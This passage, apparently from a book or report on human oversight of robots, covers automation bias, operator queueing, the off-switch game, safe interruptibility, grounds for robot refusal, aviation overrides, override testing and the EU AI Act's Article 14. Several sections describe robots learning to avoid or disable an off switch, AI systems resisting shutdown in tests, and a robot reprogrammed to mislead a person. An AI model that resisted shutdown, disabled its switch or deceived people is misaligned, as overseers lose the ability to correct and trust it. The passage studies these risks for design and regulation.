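Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it and acting on wrong advice. Louis's operator makes the first error if he trusts a reading that Louis is in his chair and ignores the empty chair in the camera picture. He makes the second if the robot recommends lifting Louis and he approves without looking at the twisted leg. The safety report describes evidence of this bias in work with current AI tools, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

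Some people make the opposite error and distrust a machine even when it is right. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and it leads to wrongful overrides. Training that only teaches operators to be suspicious may therefore replace one kind of mistake with another.

Supervisors also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening around the machine and how it is responding. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises research showing that people's minds wander during monotonous supervision, and that an unexpected failure may not leave them enough time to recover awareness. Looking in the right direction doesn't prevent this. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes earlier work in which drivers looked further ahead while the car steered itself, but drove less steadily once they took over.

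The third problem is that skills fade through disuse, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. Victor and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others that pooled 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar work. More automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when something failed.

A newer meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers human–AI teams more broadly and automatically adds new studies as they appear. In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a third of a standard deviation (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This undermines the assumption that a human and a machine together will combine the strengths of both. However, the finding is not specific to robots, and it does not show that adding a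 person makes a machine worse. In some experiments the person may have been better alone, and the machine's advice may have made their performance worse.

### One operator, many robots

These studies mostly gave each person one machine to watch. An operator at a call centre may have dozens, and must spend the first part of every request working out which room he is looking at and what has gone wrong. His workload in minutes per hour is

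*requests per robot per hour × number of robots × minutes per request*.

Suppose each robot asks for help once every five hours and each request takes three minutes to handle. Fifty robots then take up 0.2 × 50 × 3 = 30 minutes of an operator's time every hour, and a hundred robots take up the whole hour.

Even if one operator has more than enough total time to handle ninety robots, a queue forms long before the operator is fully occupied, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, with requests arriving at random and varying in length, the average wait is *m·u/(1 − u)*, where *m* is the average number of minutes per request and *u* is the share of time the operator is busy.

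| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 3 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30% | 1.3 minutes | 15% |
| 50 | 50% | 3 minutes | 30% |
| 80 | 80% | 12 minutes | 65% |
| 90 | 90% | 27 minutes | 81% |
| 100 | 100% | Grows without limit | Eventually almost all |

(The formula lets a robot send new requests while it waits. If it sends none, the waits are shorter, especially in the last rows.)

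In the earlier calculation for Louis, the best policy for his robot was to wait three minutes for an answer and then act alone. If one operator supervised eighty robots, about two thirds of requests would pass that limit before the operator had looked at them. The robots would therefore act alone in most cases, even if company policy called for human control. A manager who doubles the number of robots per operator also shifts decisions from the operator to the robots.

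A small increase in the time each request takes can overwhelm an operator who is already near full load. If requests from eighty robots took four minutes each instead of three, the operator would have 64 minutes of work every hour. When two operators share a single queue from 160 robots, people wait 5.3 minutes on average, compared with 12 minutes when each operator handles eighty robots alone.

The formula assumes that requests are independent, so it leaves out the most dangerous case, in which many robots request help at once. A power cut or a faulty software update can do this to twenty robots, and a single operator would reach the last of them after 57 minutes. Companies that remotely assist driverless taxis have to plan for this too.

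### What improves performance

Halving the number of requests from the eighty robots would cut the calculated average wait from 12 minutes to 2. This helps only if the eliminated requests were unnecessary, and a manufacturer could just as easily halve the number by making its robots overconfident.

The content of an alert probably matters as much as the number of alerts. Volvo's reminders told drivers to pay attention, and they did, but they didn't know the car was not going to brake. An alert such as "I will not stop for this object" would tell them, though a robot can give it only if it has detected the object and can identify its own limits. Victor and colleagues recommend that designers either avoid relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. The experiment is better evidence of what drivers didn't know than of the value of any particular alert, which still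 needs testing.

Pilots have long practised for rare failures. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, an opinion column in The Straits Times, mentions that airlines train pilots in how automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand now and then. A call centre could do the same by simulating failures during quiet hours and having operators steer a robot every week. This seems sensible, but a column about pilots is weak evidence for it. In the Volvo study, some drivers crashed despite the classroom training, which is a reason to prefer practice to lectures, but the study did not compare the two.

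Each request should also state its deadline. Suppose one robot asks for help and can wait ten minutes, and a moment later another asks and can wait only four. Each request takes three minutes to handle. An operator who answers in order of arrival finishes the second after six minutes, which is too late. If he can see the deadlines, he can handle the urgent request first and finish both in time. The deadlines have to be accurate, though, and an operator with too much work will still miss some of them.

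People who may stop a robot also need to know that they won't suffer for it. London's railway byelaws fine anyone who sets off an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so pranksters can be punished without penalizing honest mistakes. An employer can adopt the same rule, and should not count needless stops against an operator's productivity. Permission alone isn't enough, as the escalator at Davis station shows and, on a larger scale, so does aviation. Pilots are required to abandon an unstable approach to a runway and go around, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to a Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites. The industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find difficult to ignore.

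## What the robot should do when an order looks wrong

The bystanders at Davis station did harm by not pressing a button. An operator can also do harm by giving a bad order, which the robot may be able to recognize. Suppose the nurse at Louis's clinic tells the robot to lift him out of bed. The robot has received his latest X-ray, which shows a second fracture, but the nurse hasn't seen it.

| Response | What the robot does | For it | Against it |
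| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obey | Lifts Louis | The nurse usually knows more than the robot | The nurse never learns about the fracture |
| Obey and warn | Mentions the X-ray as it starts to lift | No delay | The warning may come too late |
| Ask for confirmation | Mentions the X-ray and waits for her to repeat the order | She decides with the facts in front of her | It takes time, and people confirm out of habit |
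| Refuse | Leaves Louis in bed and explains why | It protects him even if she isn't listening | The robot may be wrong |
| Act against the person | Takes control from her if she starts the lift by joystick, and lowers him again | It works when refusing is too little | A mistake by the robot is hardest to correct |

Asking for confirmation is clearly best here, because the nurse lacks one fact, the robot can supply it in a sentence, and Louis is safe in bed meanwhile. But if the robot queried every order, she would soon learn to say yes without listening. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a robot should examine an order only when something flags it, for example when the order interrupts a task in progress or the battery is low.

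The case for plain obedience is strongest when the robot is almost part of the user. Guptasarma and Kennedy (2023), in *Considerations for the Control Design of Augmentative Robots*, discuss artificial limbs, powered wheelchairs and similar machines, which act on a person's behalf rather than alongside them. Users need to feel that they are acting through the machine, and partial autonomy can weaken that feeling. For example, a man who reaches for a hot pan with a prosthetic hand does not want to have to confirm the movement first.

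It makes most sense for a robot to act against its operator when there is no time to talk. *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle* (Narayanan, 2019) describes a program that determines when a car may take control from its driver. The program uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees instead of yes or no, so the weight given to the driver's autonomy can change continuously with the sensor readings.

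### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple model of when a robot should leave a decision to a person. The robot aims to do what is good for the person but isn't sure what that is. It has one action in mind and three options. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

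Suppose an action is worth +10 if it is good for the person and −20 if it is bad, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that it is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the person never makes mistakes, because they would allow the action only if it was good.

Real people make mistakes. Someone who chooses wrongly 30% of the time allows 70% of good actions and 30% of bad ones. Waiting for that person is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20, or 1.8, which still beats the alternatives. The result can change if the robot is more confident.

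| Option | Good with probability 0.6 | Good with probability 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | −2 | 7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a faultless person | 6 | 9 |
| Wait for a person who errs 30% of the time | 1.8 | 5.7 |

In the right-hand column, the robot does better by ignoring the fallible person. With these figures, it should wait for that person only if it estimates the chance that the action is good at between about 46% and 82%. It should switch itself off if its estimate is lower and act if its estimate is higher.

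Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, however confident the robot is. The person presses the switch only when the action would do harm, so the robot loses nothing by allowing it. This result depends on the press being evidence about what the person wants. If lightning, instead of the person, switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2 in the first case and half of 7 in the second, and the robot would do better to choose for itself.

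Their example of a person too unreliable for a robot to wait for is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car. The car has a clear task, and the toddler is unlikely to spot a fault or respond sensibly to one, so people would not want an off switch within the child's reach.

Designers could make robots so unsure that they always wait, but a robot that is unsure of everything is of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also makes this point. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

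The model also has a gap that matters for safety, because it assumes the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's response. If the robot could find out some other way, it might gain by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then deciding for itself.

### What obedience costs

In the game, the person only permits or forbids, but in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the person gives a series of orders, which the robot uses to estimate what the person cares about. A robot that obeys every order can do no better than the orders it gets. If the person is not perfectly rational, the robot can do better by acting on a good estimate, but this means sometimes disobeying. It disobeys more as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are right. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying,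 though it also takes longer to learn from their orders.

These results assume that the robot has the right model of what people care about. Suppose Louis can set his room to 17, 19 or 21 degrees, and his robot assumes that he cares only about warmth and wants either as much or as little of it as possible. Neither preference makes 19 the best choice. If Louis asks for 19 because he likes to be warm but worries about the heating bill, the robot will always treat his order as a mistake.

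Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that the person might care about. A robot that left out some relevant features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the blindly obedient one. So it is safer to let the robot consider too many possible reasons for an order than too few.

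They also propose that the robot obey its first ten orders, say, and check whether any preferences it can represent would explain each one. If too many orders can't be explained this way, the robot's model is probably wrong, and it should go on obeying. In the case of Louis's thermostat, this check would reveal the problem within a day.

The off-switch game shows why this caution is worthwhile. Suppose the robot is 90% confident that its action is good, but the true probability is 60%. If it acts, it expects to gain 7 but loses 2 on average. If it waits for the fallible person, it gains 1.8 on average, which is 3.8 better than acting. If the 90% is accurate, waiting is only 1.3 worse than acting. The robot should therefore wait if there is more than about a one-in-four chance that the true probability is 60% rather than 90%.

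A robot can make that adjustment only for errors it suspects, and it doesn't suspect a missing feature. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err towards obedience. That is good advice for the case they model, a robot with one user whose interests it shares, but it doesn't settle what to do when a user's order would hurt somebody else.

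### Learning from interruptions

Switching off a robot that learns by trial and error can accidentally teach it to avoid being switched off. Suppose a robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the owner keeps the robot dry by switching it off and carrying it inside before it scores. Going outside now earns 0.5 points on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. With other rewards, a robot might learn to block the switch, or to provoke interruptions because it gains from them.

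Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed safe interruptibility in 2016 to address this problem. An agent is safely interruptible if it ends up learning the same behaviour it would have learned without interruptions. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in what the robot does, imposed from outside, and not as part of the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that some learning methods can then find the best behaviour as if nobody had interfered, provided interruptions don't happen too often.

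Interruptions don't distort what a robot learns through Q-learning, a common method. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the robot will make the best choices afterwards, whatever it actually does next. Sarsa, a related method, learns from what the robot actually does next, so interruptions distort its estimates unless engineers modify it.

Safe interruptibility and the off-switch game differ on whether a robot learns from being stopped. In the off-switch game, the robot treats a press of the button as evidence that its action was probably bad. A safely interruptible robot ignores the press when it learns, so if the operator stops it from running into someone, it won't learn from the stop to keep away from that person. Designers probably need two signals, a stop that the robot doesn't learn from and a separate correction that it does learn from.

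Neither idea guarantees that a robot will obey the switch. Some recent AI systems have resisted shutdown in tests, and Perez thinks engineers have made real progress against this resistance but have not yet found a robust solution.

### Grounds for refusing

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an order:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do the task?
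2. Capacity: is it physically able to?
3. Priority and timing: can it do the task right now?
4. Social role: does the person's role oblige it to obey?
5. Permissibility: would the task violate a moral or other norm?

Researchers tried part of this on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, that was standing near the edge of a surface. A person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected nothing to stand on, so it refused and explained why. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that it was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked.

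The demonstration shows why it helps for a robot to explain a refusal: the person learned what was wrong and could fix it. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the wording of a refusal matters too. But the Nao accepted the promise without checking it, and would have walked off the edge just as readily if somebody had made the same promise as a joke. A robot that can be persuaded to carry out an order it first refused needs some way to check what people tell it, particularly when someone other than the robot would suffer the consequences.

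The guide dog is the usual model for a robot that refuses orders when it should. Trainers teach the dog to disobey an order to cross when a car is coming. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that robots need the same skill. She describes five steps that she and Peter Stone proposed. The robot keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety. It works out what the handler currently wants, then how the handler plans to get it. It checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing goal. If there is a conflict, the robot proposes an alternative, asks a question or, if necessary, overrides the order.

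The third step lets the robot object early. Suppose a blind woman tells her guide robot to turn left. The turn is safe, but the route leads to a crossing she can't safely use. A robot that checked only the next move would turn left and then refuse at the kerb. If the robot looks further ahead, it can suggest another street before they turn, so she can still reach her destination safely.

Mirsky would also limit the study of disobedience, for now, to settings where the robot and its users share the same goals, as with guide robots, and would exclude law enforcement. She wants the robot's freedom to disobey to have clear boundaries and its designers to keep ultimate control. Such boundaries are easy to cross, even in her own examples. She says that at the lowest level of autonomy the user decides whether to accept a correction, but her example of that level is a grammar checker that changes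 a legal document after the user has rejected the change. This overrides the user's decision, and the user may not notice, whereas a guide dog that stays at the kerb leaves the user to decide what to do next.

### Which refusals a person may override

A robot that refuses can be wrong, so somebody has to decide which refusals are final. Slavkovik and colleagues propose the following scheme.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
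| --- | --- |
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
| It endangers the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It endangers the robot | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

Anyone who overrides a refusal must show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the robot refused on moral or legal grounds, they must also debate those grounds with it.

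Bystanders can't consent to a risk that the user takes on their behalf, which is a good reason for the third row but also counts against the fifth. One of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. The people who would lose their savings haven't consented either, and the sender's acceptance of liability does little to help them. It would be better to let users override moral and legal objections only where nobody else bears a serious risk, or where obeying prevents something worse. A passenger who needs a hospital could then order a taxi to make an illegal U-turn on an empty street, but a user couldn't order the assistant to send the phishing emails.

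The second row also needs a condition. Slavkovik and colleagues say that a user may accept a danger to herself, but elsewhere they include the guide dog among cases where the user should have no choice. The handler hasn't accepted any danger, because she doesn't know about the car. A person should be able to override a warning about her own safety once she has understood it, but at a kerb there may be no time for her to understand it.

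### One line of code

A robot that can judge orders can also be made to judge them by someone else's standards. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two Nao robots. One played a person who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which one won. The other, the assistant, had this information. About once a second, it predicted what would happen to both robots under five possible actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either. It then chose the action with the best score. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that calculated the score.

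| Version | Score | What the assistant did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical | The person's outcome | Pointed to the right button if the person headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own outcome | Went to the winning button itself |
| Aggressive | The person's outcome with the sign reversed | Pointed to the wrong button if the person headed for the right one |

The assistant had to predict what the person would do and how she would react to advice in order to help her, and the same predictions let it mislead her. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots authenticate their ethical rules with a secure server, but doubted that this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing misuse requires law and regulation.

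This is a good argument for controlling who may change the rules, but a weaker one against letting robots refuse orders, because a thief can misuse an obedient robot without changing its code. The danger specific to a robot that can refuse is that someone could program it to refuse its owner. Mirsky raises a related worry, that people could get around a robot's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey, and suggests a second layer of protection. An independent stop is one such layer, because it works regardless of the robot's code.

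### When aircraft systems outrank people

People in aviation have already had to decide when to follow a machine against a human order. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the matching system on the Boeing issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

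The controller's order would have been reasonable if the systems had given no advice. But they had coordinated to send one aircraft up and the other down, and the controller didn't know that. Any human order that contradicted either instruction was likely to ruin the plan. The International Civil Aviation Organization afterwards clarified that pilots should follow the system even if a controller tells them otherwise. The rule gives the machine priority for one narrow task, where there are only seconds to act and the machine has better information than the controller. The pilots still fly the aircraft and may depart from the advice if following it would be dangerous.

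The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on American F-16 fighters takes the controls if it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. Its designers considered it more important not to hinder the pilot than to prevent a crash, so the system waits until almost the last moment to act, and the pilot can override it.

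That override is cleverer than it looks, because using it is some evidence that the pilot is fit to do so. A pilot who is flying low on purpose can override the system, but one who has blacked out in a hard turn, when the system is most useful, can't. However, a conscious pilot who has lost track of which way is up may also use the override and die as a result.

A rejected take-off is harder because either choice can be fatal. The crew can stop on the runway only until the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, after which they must take off, even with a failed engine. Suppose V1 is 150 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots every second. If an engine-failure warning comes at 110 knots, the captain has ten seconds to decide. At 147 knots he has less than one, and the warning may be false. Inagaki analysed this decision mathematically and concluded that authority should pass between the pilot and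 the automation depending on the circumstances. The case for the automation is strongest when an engine fails just below V1. Robot designers can apply the same reasoning, as long as the operator knows beforehand when authority will shift.

### Louis on the floor

Louis's case allows more time. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson programmed a Nao robot to remind patients to take their medicine and to decide when to report a refusal. It weighed the harm of a missed dose, the benefit of taking it and respect for the patient's choice. A doctor supplied facts about the drug, such as how much harm a missed dose could do and how quickly. The robot accepted the refusal if little was at stake, reminded the patient again if the danger grew, and notified the doctor only when the likely harm became serious enough.

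The program learned to balance these duties from cases on which ethicists agreed. Narayanan warns that such programs can absorb the biases of the people who supply the cases. But the timing of the report is the valuable part, however the program learned it. The program gives a refusal great weight at first and less as the danger grows.

Applied to Louis, with a delay that he agreed to before the robot arrived, it gives a workable procedure:

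1. The robot asks Louis whether he is hurt and wants help. If he doesn't answer clearly, or the robot detects bleeding or another sign of injury, it calls at once.
2. If he clearly refuses, it brings him a blanket, tells him when it will call and waits for the agreed ten minutes.
3. It then asks again. He can extend the delay once, by another ten minutes, if he still answers clearly and shows no sign of injury.
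4. After that it alerts the person he chose.

The operator in the opening example, who sees Louis on the floor after ten minutes, should first speak to him through the robot. If Louis is lucid and uses his extension, the operator should leave him alone until the extension runs out.

Although a competent man may change his mind, the agreement Louis made last year can still bind him today because it only allows others to know that he has fallen. It would not bind him if it allowed them to lift him or treat him against his will. When the neighbour arrives, he can still send her away. If he never agreed to any alert, the case is harder, but as long as he is lucid and in no immediate danger, the robot should probably do as he asks.

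### Refusing to harm and refusing to stop

The refusals defended so far are all refusals to act, but a robot that refuses to stop is more dangerous. If the clinic's robot wrongly refuses to lift Louis, the nurse can fetch a colleague and lift him by hand, but if it wrongly refuses to put him down, she may have no other way to get him out of its arms. Similarly, a guide dog may refuse to go, but its handler can always stand still. A sensible rule would therefore let a robot refuse to do harm but not refuse to stop.

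The rule causes problems when stopping itself does harm, as it would if the robot froze with Louis half out of bed. Most of these cases are resolved if "stop" means "go to the nearest safe state by the quickest safe route", which lets the robot decide how to stop but not whether to. A car in the fast lane, for example, would pull over before halting.

In some cases, a rule that lets a robot refuse to do harm but not refuse to stop contradicts itself. For example, a robot giving chest compressions to a man whose heart has stopped has no safe state until somebody takes over. If it stops before then, he will probably die, so refusing to stop is refusing to do harm.

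The robot should stop when ordered to, even if it calculates that stopping would be worse, because that calculation may be wrong. If its force sensor has failed, the robot could be crushing the man's ribs while its software reports that he needs every compression. The person who presses the button may have seen that the robot is injuring him.

It would be better for the robot to warn that the man may die and continue for a second or two unless someone presses the stop button again. The second press should stop the robot through a circuit that its software can't block. This will sometimes let a confused or malicious person kill a patient, which is a reason to limit who can press the button. The toddler on the way to preschool shouldn't have a stop button, but a remote operator should have one that works.

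## Testing an override and assigning responsibility

A stop button that works on the test bench may still fail in a hospital. The remote operator may be busy with another robot, or stopping may make the robot drop a patient it is carrying. To show that an override works, engineers have to test the robot, the connection and the operator together, in conditions close to normal use.

### A requirement the system can fail

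In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 standards, reports and papers, and sorted them into 21 kinds. One kind, with 11 requirements, covers override and shutdown. Mavridou and colleagues call it vital that the override itself avoids inadvertent harm to the crew and the vehicle. They mention crew and vehicle because they took much of their framework from a NASA standard, but the same rule protects the patient in a clinic.

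"The operator shall be able to override the robot" is hard to test because it doesn't say how quickly or with what result. A testable requirement for the robot that lifts Louis might read:

*If the robot starts a lift while the patient's leg is caught in the bedclothes, a remote operator supervising fifty robots shall order a stop within four seconds of the robot's alert, in at least 95% of cases. The robot shall then return the patient to the bed without exceeding its force limit.*

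This requirement specifies the danger, the operator's workload, the deadline, the success rate and the state the robot must end in. Pressing the button in time does not meet the requirement if the robot lets Louis fall.

Other requirements in the taxonomy cover what happens just before and after the override. The robot should alert the operator when it changes mode during a safety-critical operation, and indicate whether the person or the machine should do the next task. After a failure, it should resume only when someone outside the shared workspace deliberately restarts it. If a handover fails, it should stay in a safe state. An override test should check these requirements too, since an operator who stops the robot correctly can still cause an accident by restarting it too soon.

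Mavridou and colleagues found no case studies with ethical requirements, and only nine of their 361 requirements concern monitoring the human's performance. Designers who want to test what an operator does when Louis refuses help will have to write most of the requirements themselves.

### Faults and staged dilemmas

Engineers test rare failures by causing them on purpose, a method called fault injection. With a weighted dummy in the patient's place, they could freeze the lifting robot's camera picture, delay the operator's commands by two seconds, make the force sensor report half the true weight, or cut the connection mid-lift.

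The test also needs many lifts without faults. Otherwise, nobody can count wrongful overrides, and operators soon learn to expect a fault on every lift. A second obstacle would have surprised the Volvo drivers much less than the first. A realistic test therefore needs many operators, or a few faults hidden in weeks of ordinary shifts.

A dilemma is harder to score, because people may disagree about the right answer. But if Louis has agreed to a procedure in advance, testers can check whether the operator follows it. An actor on the floor plays Louis, and in one version he answers clearly and asks for his extra ten minutes, so the operator should wait. In another he is bleeding, so the operator should make sure help is coming at once.

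Even without an agreed procedure, testers can check whether the robot detected the conflict, whether it requested input early enough and whether the operator had the relevant facts. They can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's accent or skin colour, and see whether the operator's decisions change. This could expose an operator's prejudice even when each decision looks defensible on its own.

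### What to measure

Suppose testers stage 400 lifts and make the robot go wrong in 40 of them. The operator intervenes in time in 34 of the 40, too late in 4 and not at all in 2. The operator also interrupts 9 of the 360 lifts that were going well.

| Measure | Result | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed interventions made in time | 34 of 40 | 85% |
| Wrongful overrides | 9 of 360 | 2.5% |
| Faulty lifts that ended with the dummy safely on the bed | 31 of 40 | 78% |
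| Overrides followed by a correct recovery | 43 of 47 | 91% |

A recovery is correct if the operator knew who had control, the robot stayed still until someone restarted it, and the next lift went normally.

The wrongful override rate is *f* in the expected-value test. For *c*, the chance of correcting a wrong decision, the designer should use the 78% figure, because an operator who stops the robot in time but drops the dummy hasn't corrected the decision.

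Testers should also repeat the 40 faults without an operator and let the robot use its fallback. If the fallback returns the dummy safely to bed in 33 cases, an operator who did so in 31 is no improvement.

The test also gives a misleading balance of good and bad interventions, because the testers made faults unusually common. If the robot goes wrong in one lift in 200 on the ward and the operator performs as he did in the test, in 10,000 lifts he will intervene in time on about 42 of the 50 faulty ones and wrongly interrupt about 250 good ones. He may also become complacent and do worse than in the test.

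### How many trials are enough

Suppose an operator intervenes correctly in all 30 trials that need it. An operator who fails one time in twenty would still have about a 21% chance of a perfect score. By the calculation used earlier for a robot's test record, the 95% upper bound on the operator's failure rate is about 9.5%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives 10%. The clinic therefore can't rule out that the operator fails almost one time in ten.

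The table shows how many needed interventions a test must include to support stronger claims with 95% confidence.

| Claim about the failure rate | No failures in the test | One failure | Two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

If one staged lift in ten contains a fault, testers need almost 3,000 lifts to get 299 that require intervention. They also have to set the number of trials beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they continue after a failure until the results look good.

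The table assumes independent trials, but 30 trials with one operator are weak evidence of how other operators would perform. Suppose ten operators do 30 trials each, and results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.1. Under a standard correction, their 300 trials provide about as much information as 77 independent ones, so a perfect score supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 4%, not 1%. It is better to test many operators a few times each.

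No clinic will stage 3,000 emergencies to test its operators, so a manufacturer that needs a failure rate below one in a thousand should rely mostly on a speed limit or an automatic fallback to achieve it. Engineers can test these thousands of times, whereas operators would get tired or start to suspect that the emergencies were staged. The manufacturer can then make a modest claim about the operator's reliability and check it against what happens in service.

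### What the log should contain

To check the claim later, or to find out what went wrong in an accident, investigators need to know what the robot proposed, what alert it gave, who held control, what the person did and why. The "black box" that the 2006 roadmap suggested could record most of this. Here is an invented log of one lift:

| Time | Event | In control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:02:10.0 | Robot proposes a lift and begins it | Robot |
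| 14:02:10.6 | Force sensor reports an unexpected load; robot sends an alert | Robot |
| 14:02:13.1 | Alert appears on the operator's screen | Robot |
| 14:02:14.9 | Operator presses stop | Operator |
| 14:02:15.2 | Robot begins to lower the patient | Operator, through the stop |
| 14:02:19.0 | Patient is on the bed; robot waits for a restart | Operator |
| 14:06 | Operator gives the reason: leg caught in the sheet | Operator |

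The operator pressed stop 4.3 seconds after the robot sent its alert and missed the four-second deadline. But the alert took 2.5 seconds to reach his screen, and he needed only 1.8 seconds to respond. If the log didn't record when the alert appeared, he would look slow and the clinic might retrain him instead of repairing its network. The robot and the operator's console also need synchronised clocks, because otherwise the log could give the wrong figure for the network delay.

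The operator should give his reason for stopping the robot immediately afterwards, because asking for it first would delay the stop. The log should also include alerts that he saw and decided not to act on. Otherwise nobody can tell a considered decision from inattention. The operator needs access to the log too, since he can't use it to defend himself if only the manufacturer can read it. Mavridou and colleagues quote a requirement that the robot make its data available to both the crew and the ground staff.

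Louis also has an interest in this, because a complete record of his robot's work would capture his private life. Keeping the sensor data from the minute before and the minute after each alert or override would usually be enough.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for listed sensitive uses and safety components of certain products. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

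| Clause | What it requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | The operator's screen shows Louis, not just "all well" |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse | The provider plans for visitors who lean on the robot |
| 3 | Oversight matches the risk, the autonomy and the context; the provider builds it in or specifies what the deployer should do | The provider fits a stop button and tells the clinic how many operators it needs |
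| 4(a) | The overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits and detect anomalies | They know that the robot can't see a leg under a sheet |
| 4(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | They compare a reading with the camera picture |
| 4(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | They know what "90% confident" means |
| 4(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The nurse lifts Louis by hand |
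| 4(e) | They can intervene, or interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The robot puts Louis back on the bed and stops |
| 5 | For remote biometric identification, two competent people confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses | A patrol robot's operator doesn't act alone on a face match |

Clause 4(e) of the European Commission's *Article 14* calls for "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This assumes that the system can stop safely, which a robot giving chest compressions can't. The power to "reverse" an output in clause 4(d) also suits a computer's recommendation better than a lift that a robot has already performed. Perez points out that the stop requirement doesn't specify who may stop the system or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

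Article 14 sets no success rate for overrides, but clause 1, which DATUREX's *Art. 14 AI Act* reproduces, requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". An assessor could reasonably read that word as requiring test results like those described above. A provider might argue that a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a red button satisfy clause 4, which requires it to enable people to oversee the system. But many of the Volvo drivers crashed even though they had instructions and working brakes.

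Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This should rule out a supervisor who has to watch forty screens and has no authority to take a robot out of service. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and both providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

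None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Article 14. The Act's duty on staff training already applies to many systems, but the regulation softened it. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level.

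A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A manufacturer could therefore sell a robot with a weak override for years by leaving the design unchanged, while improving the robot might make the full duties apply.

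### Robots as machinery

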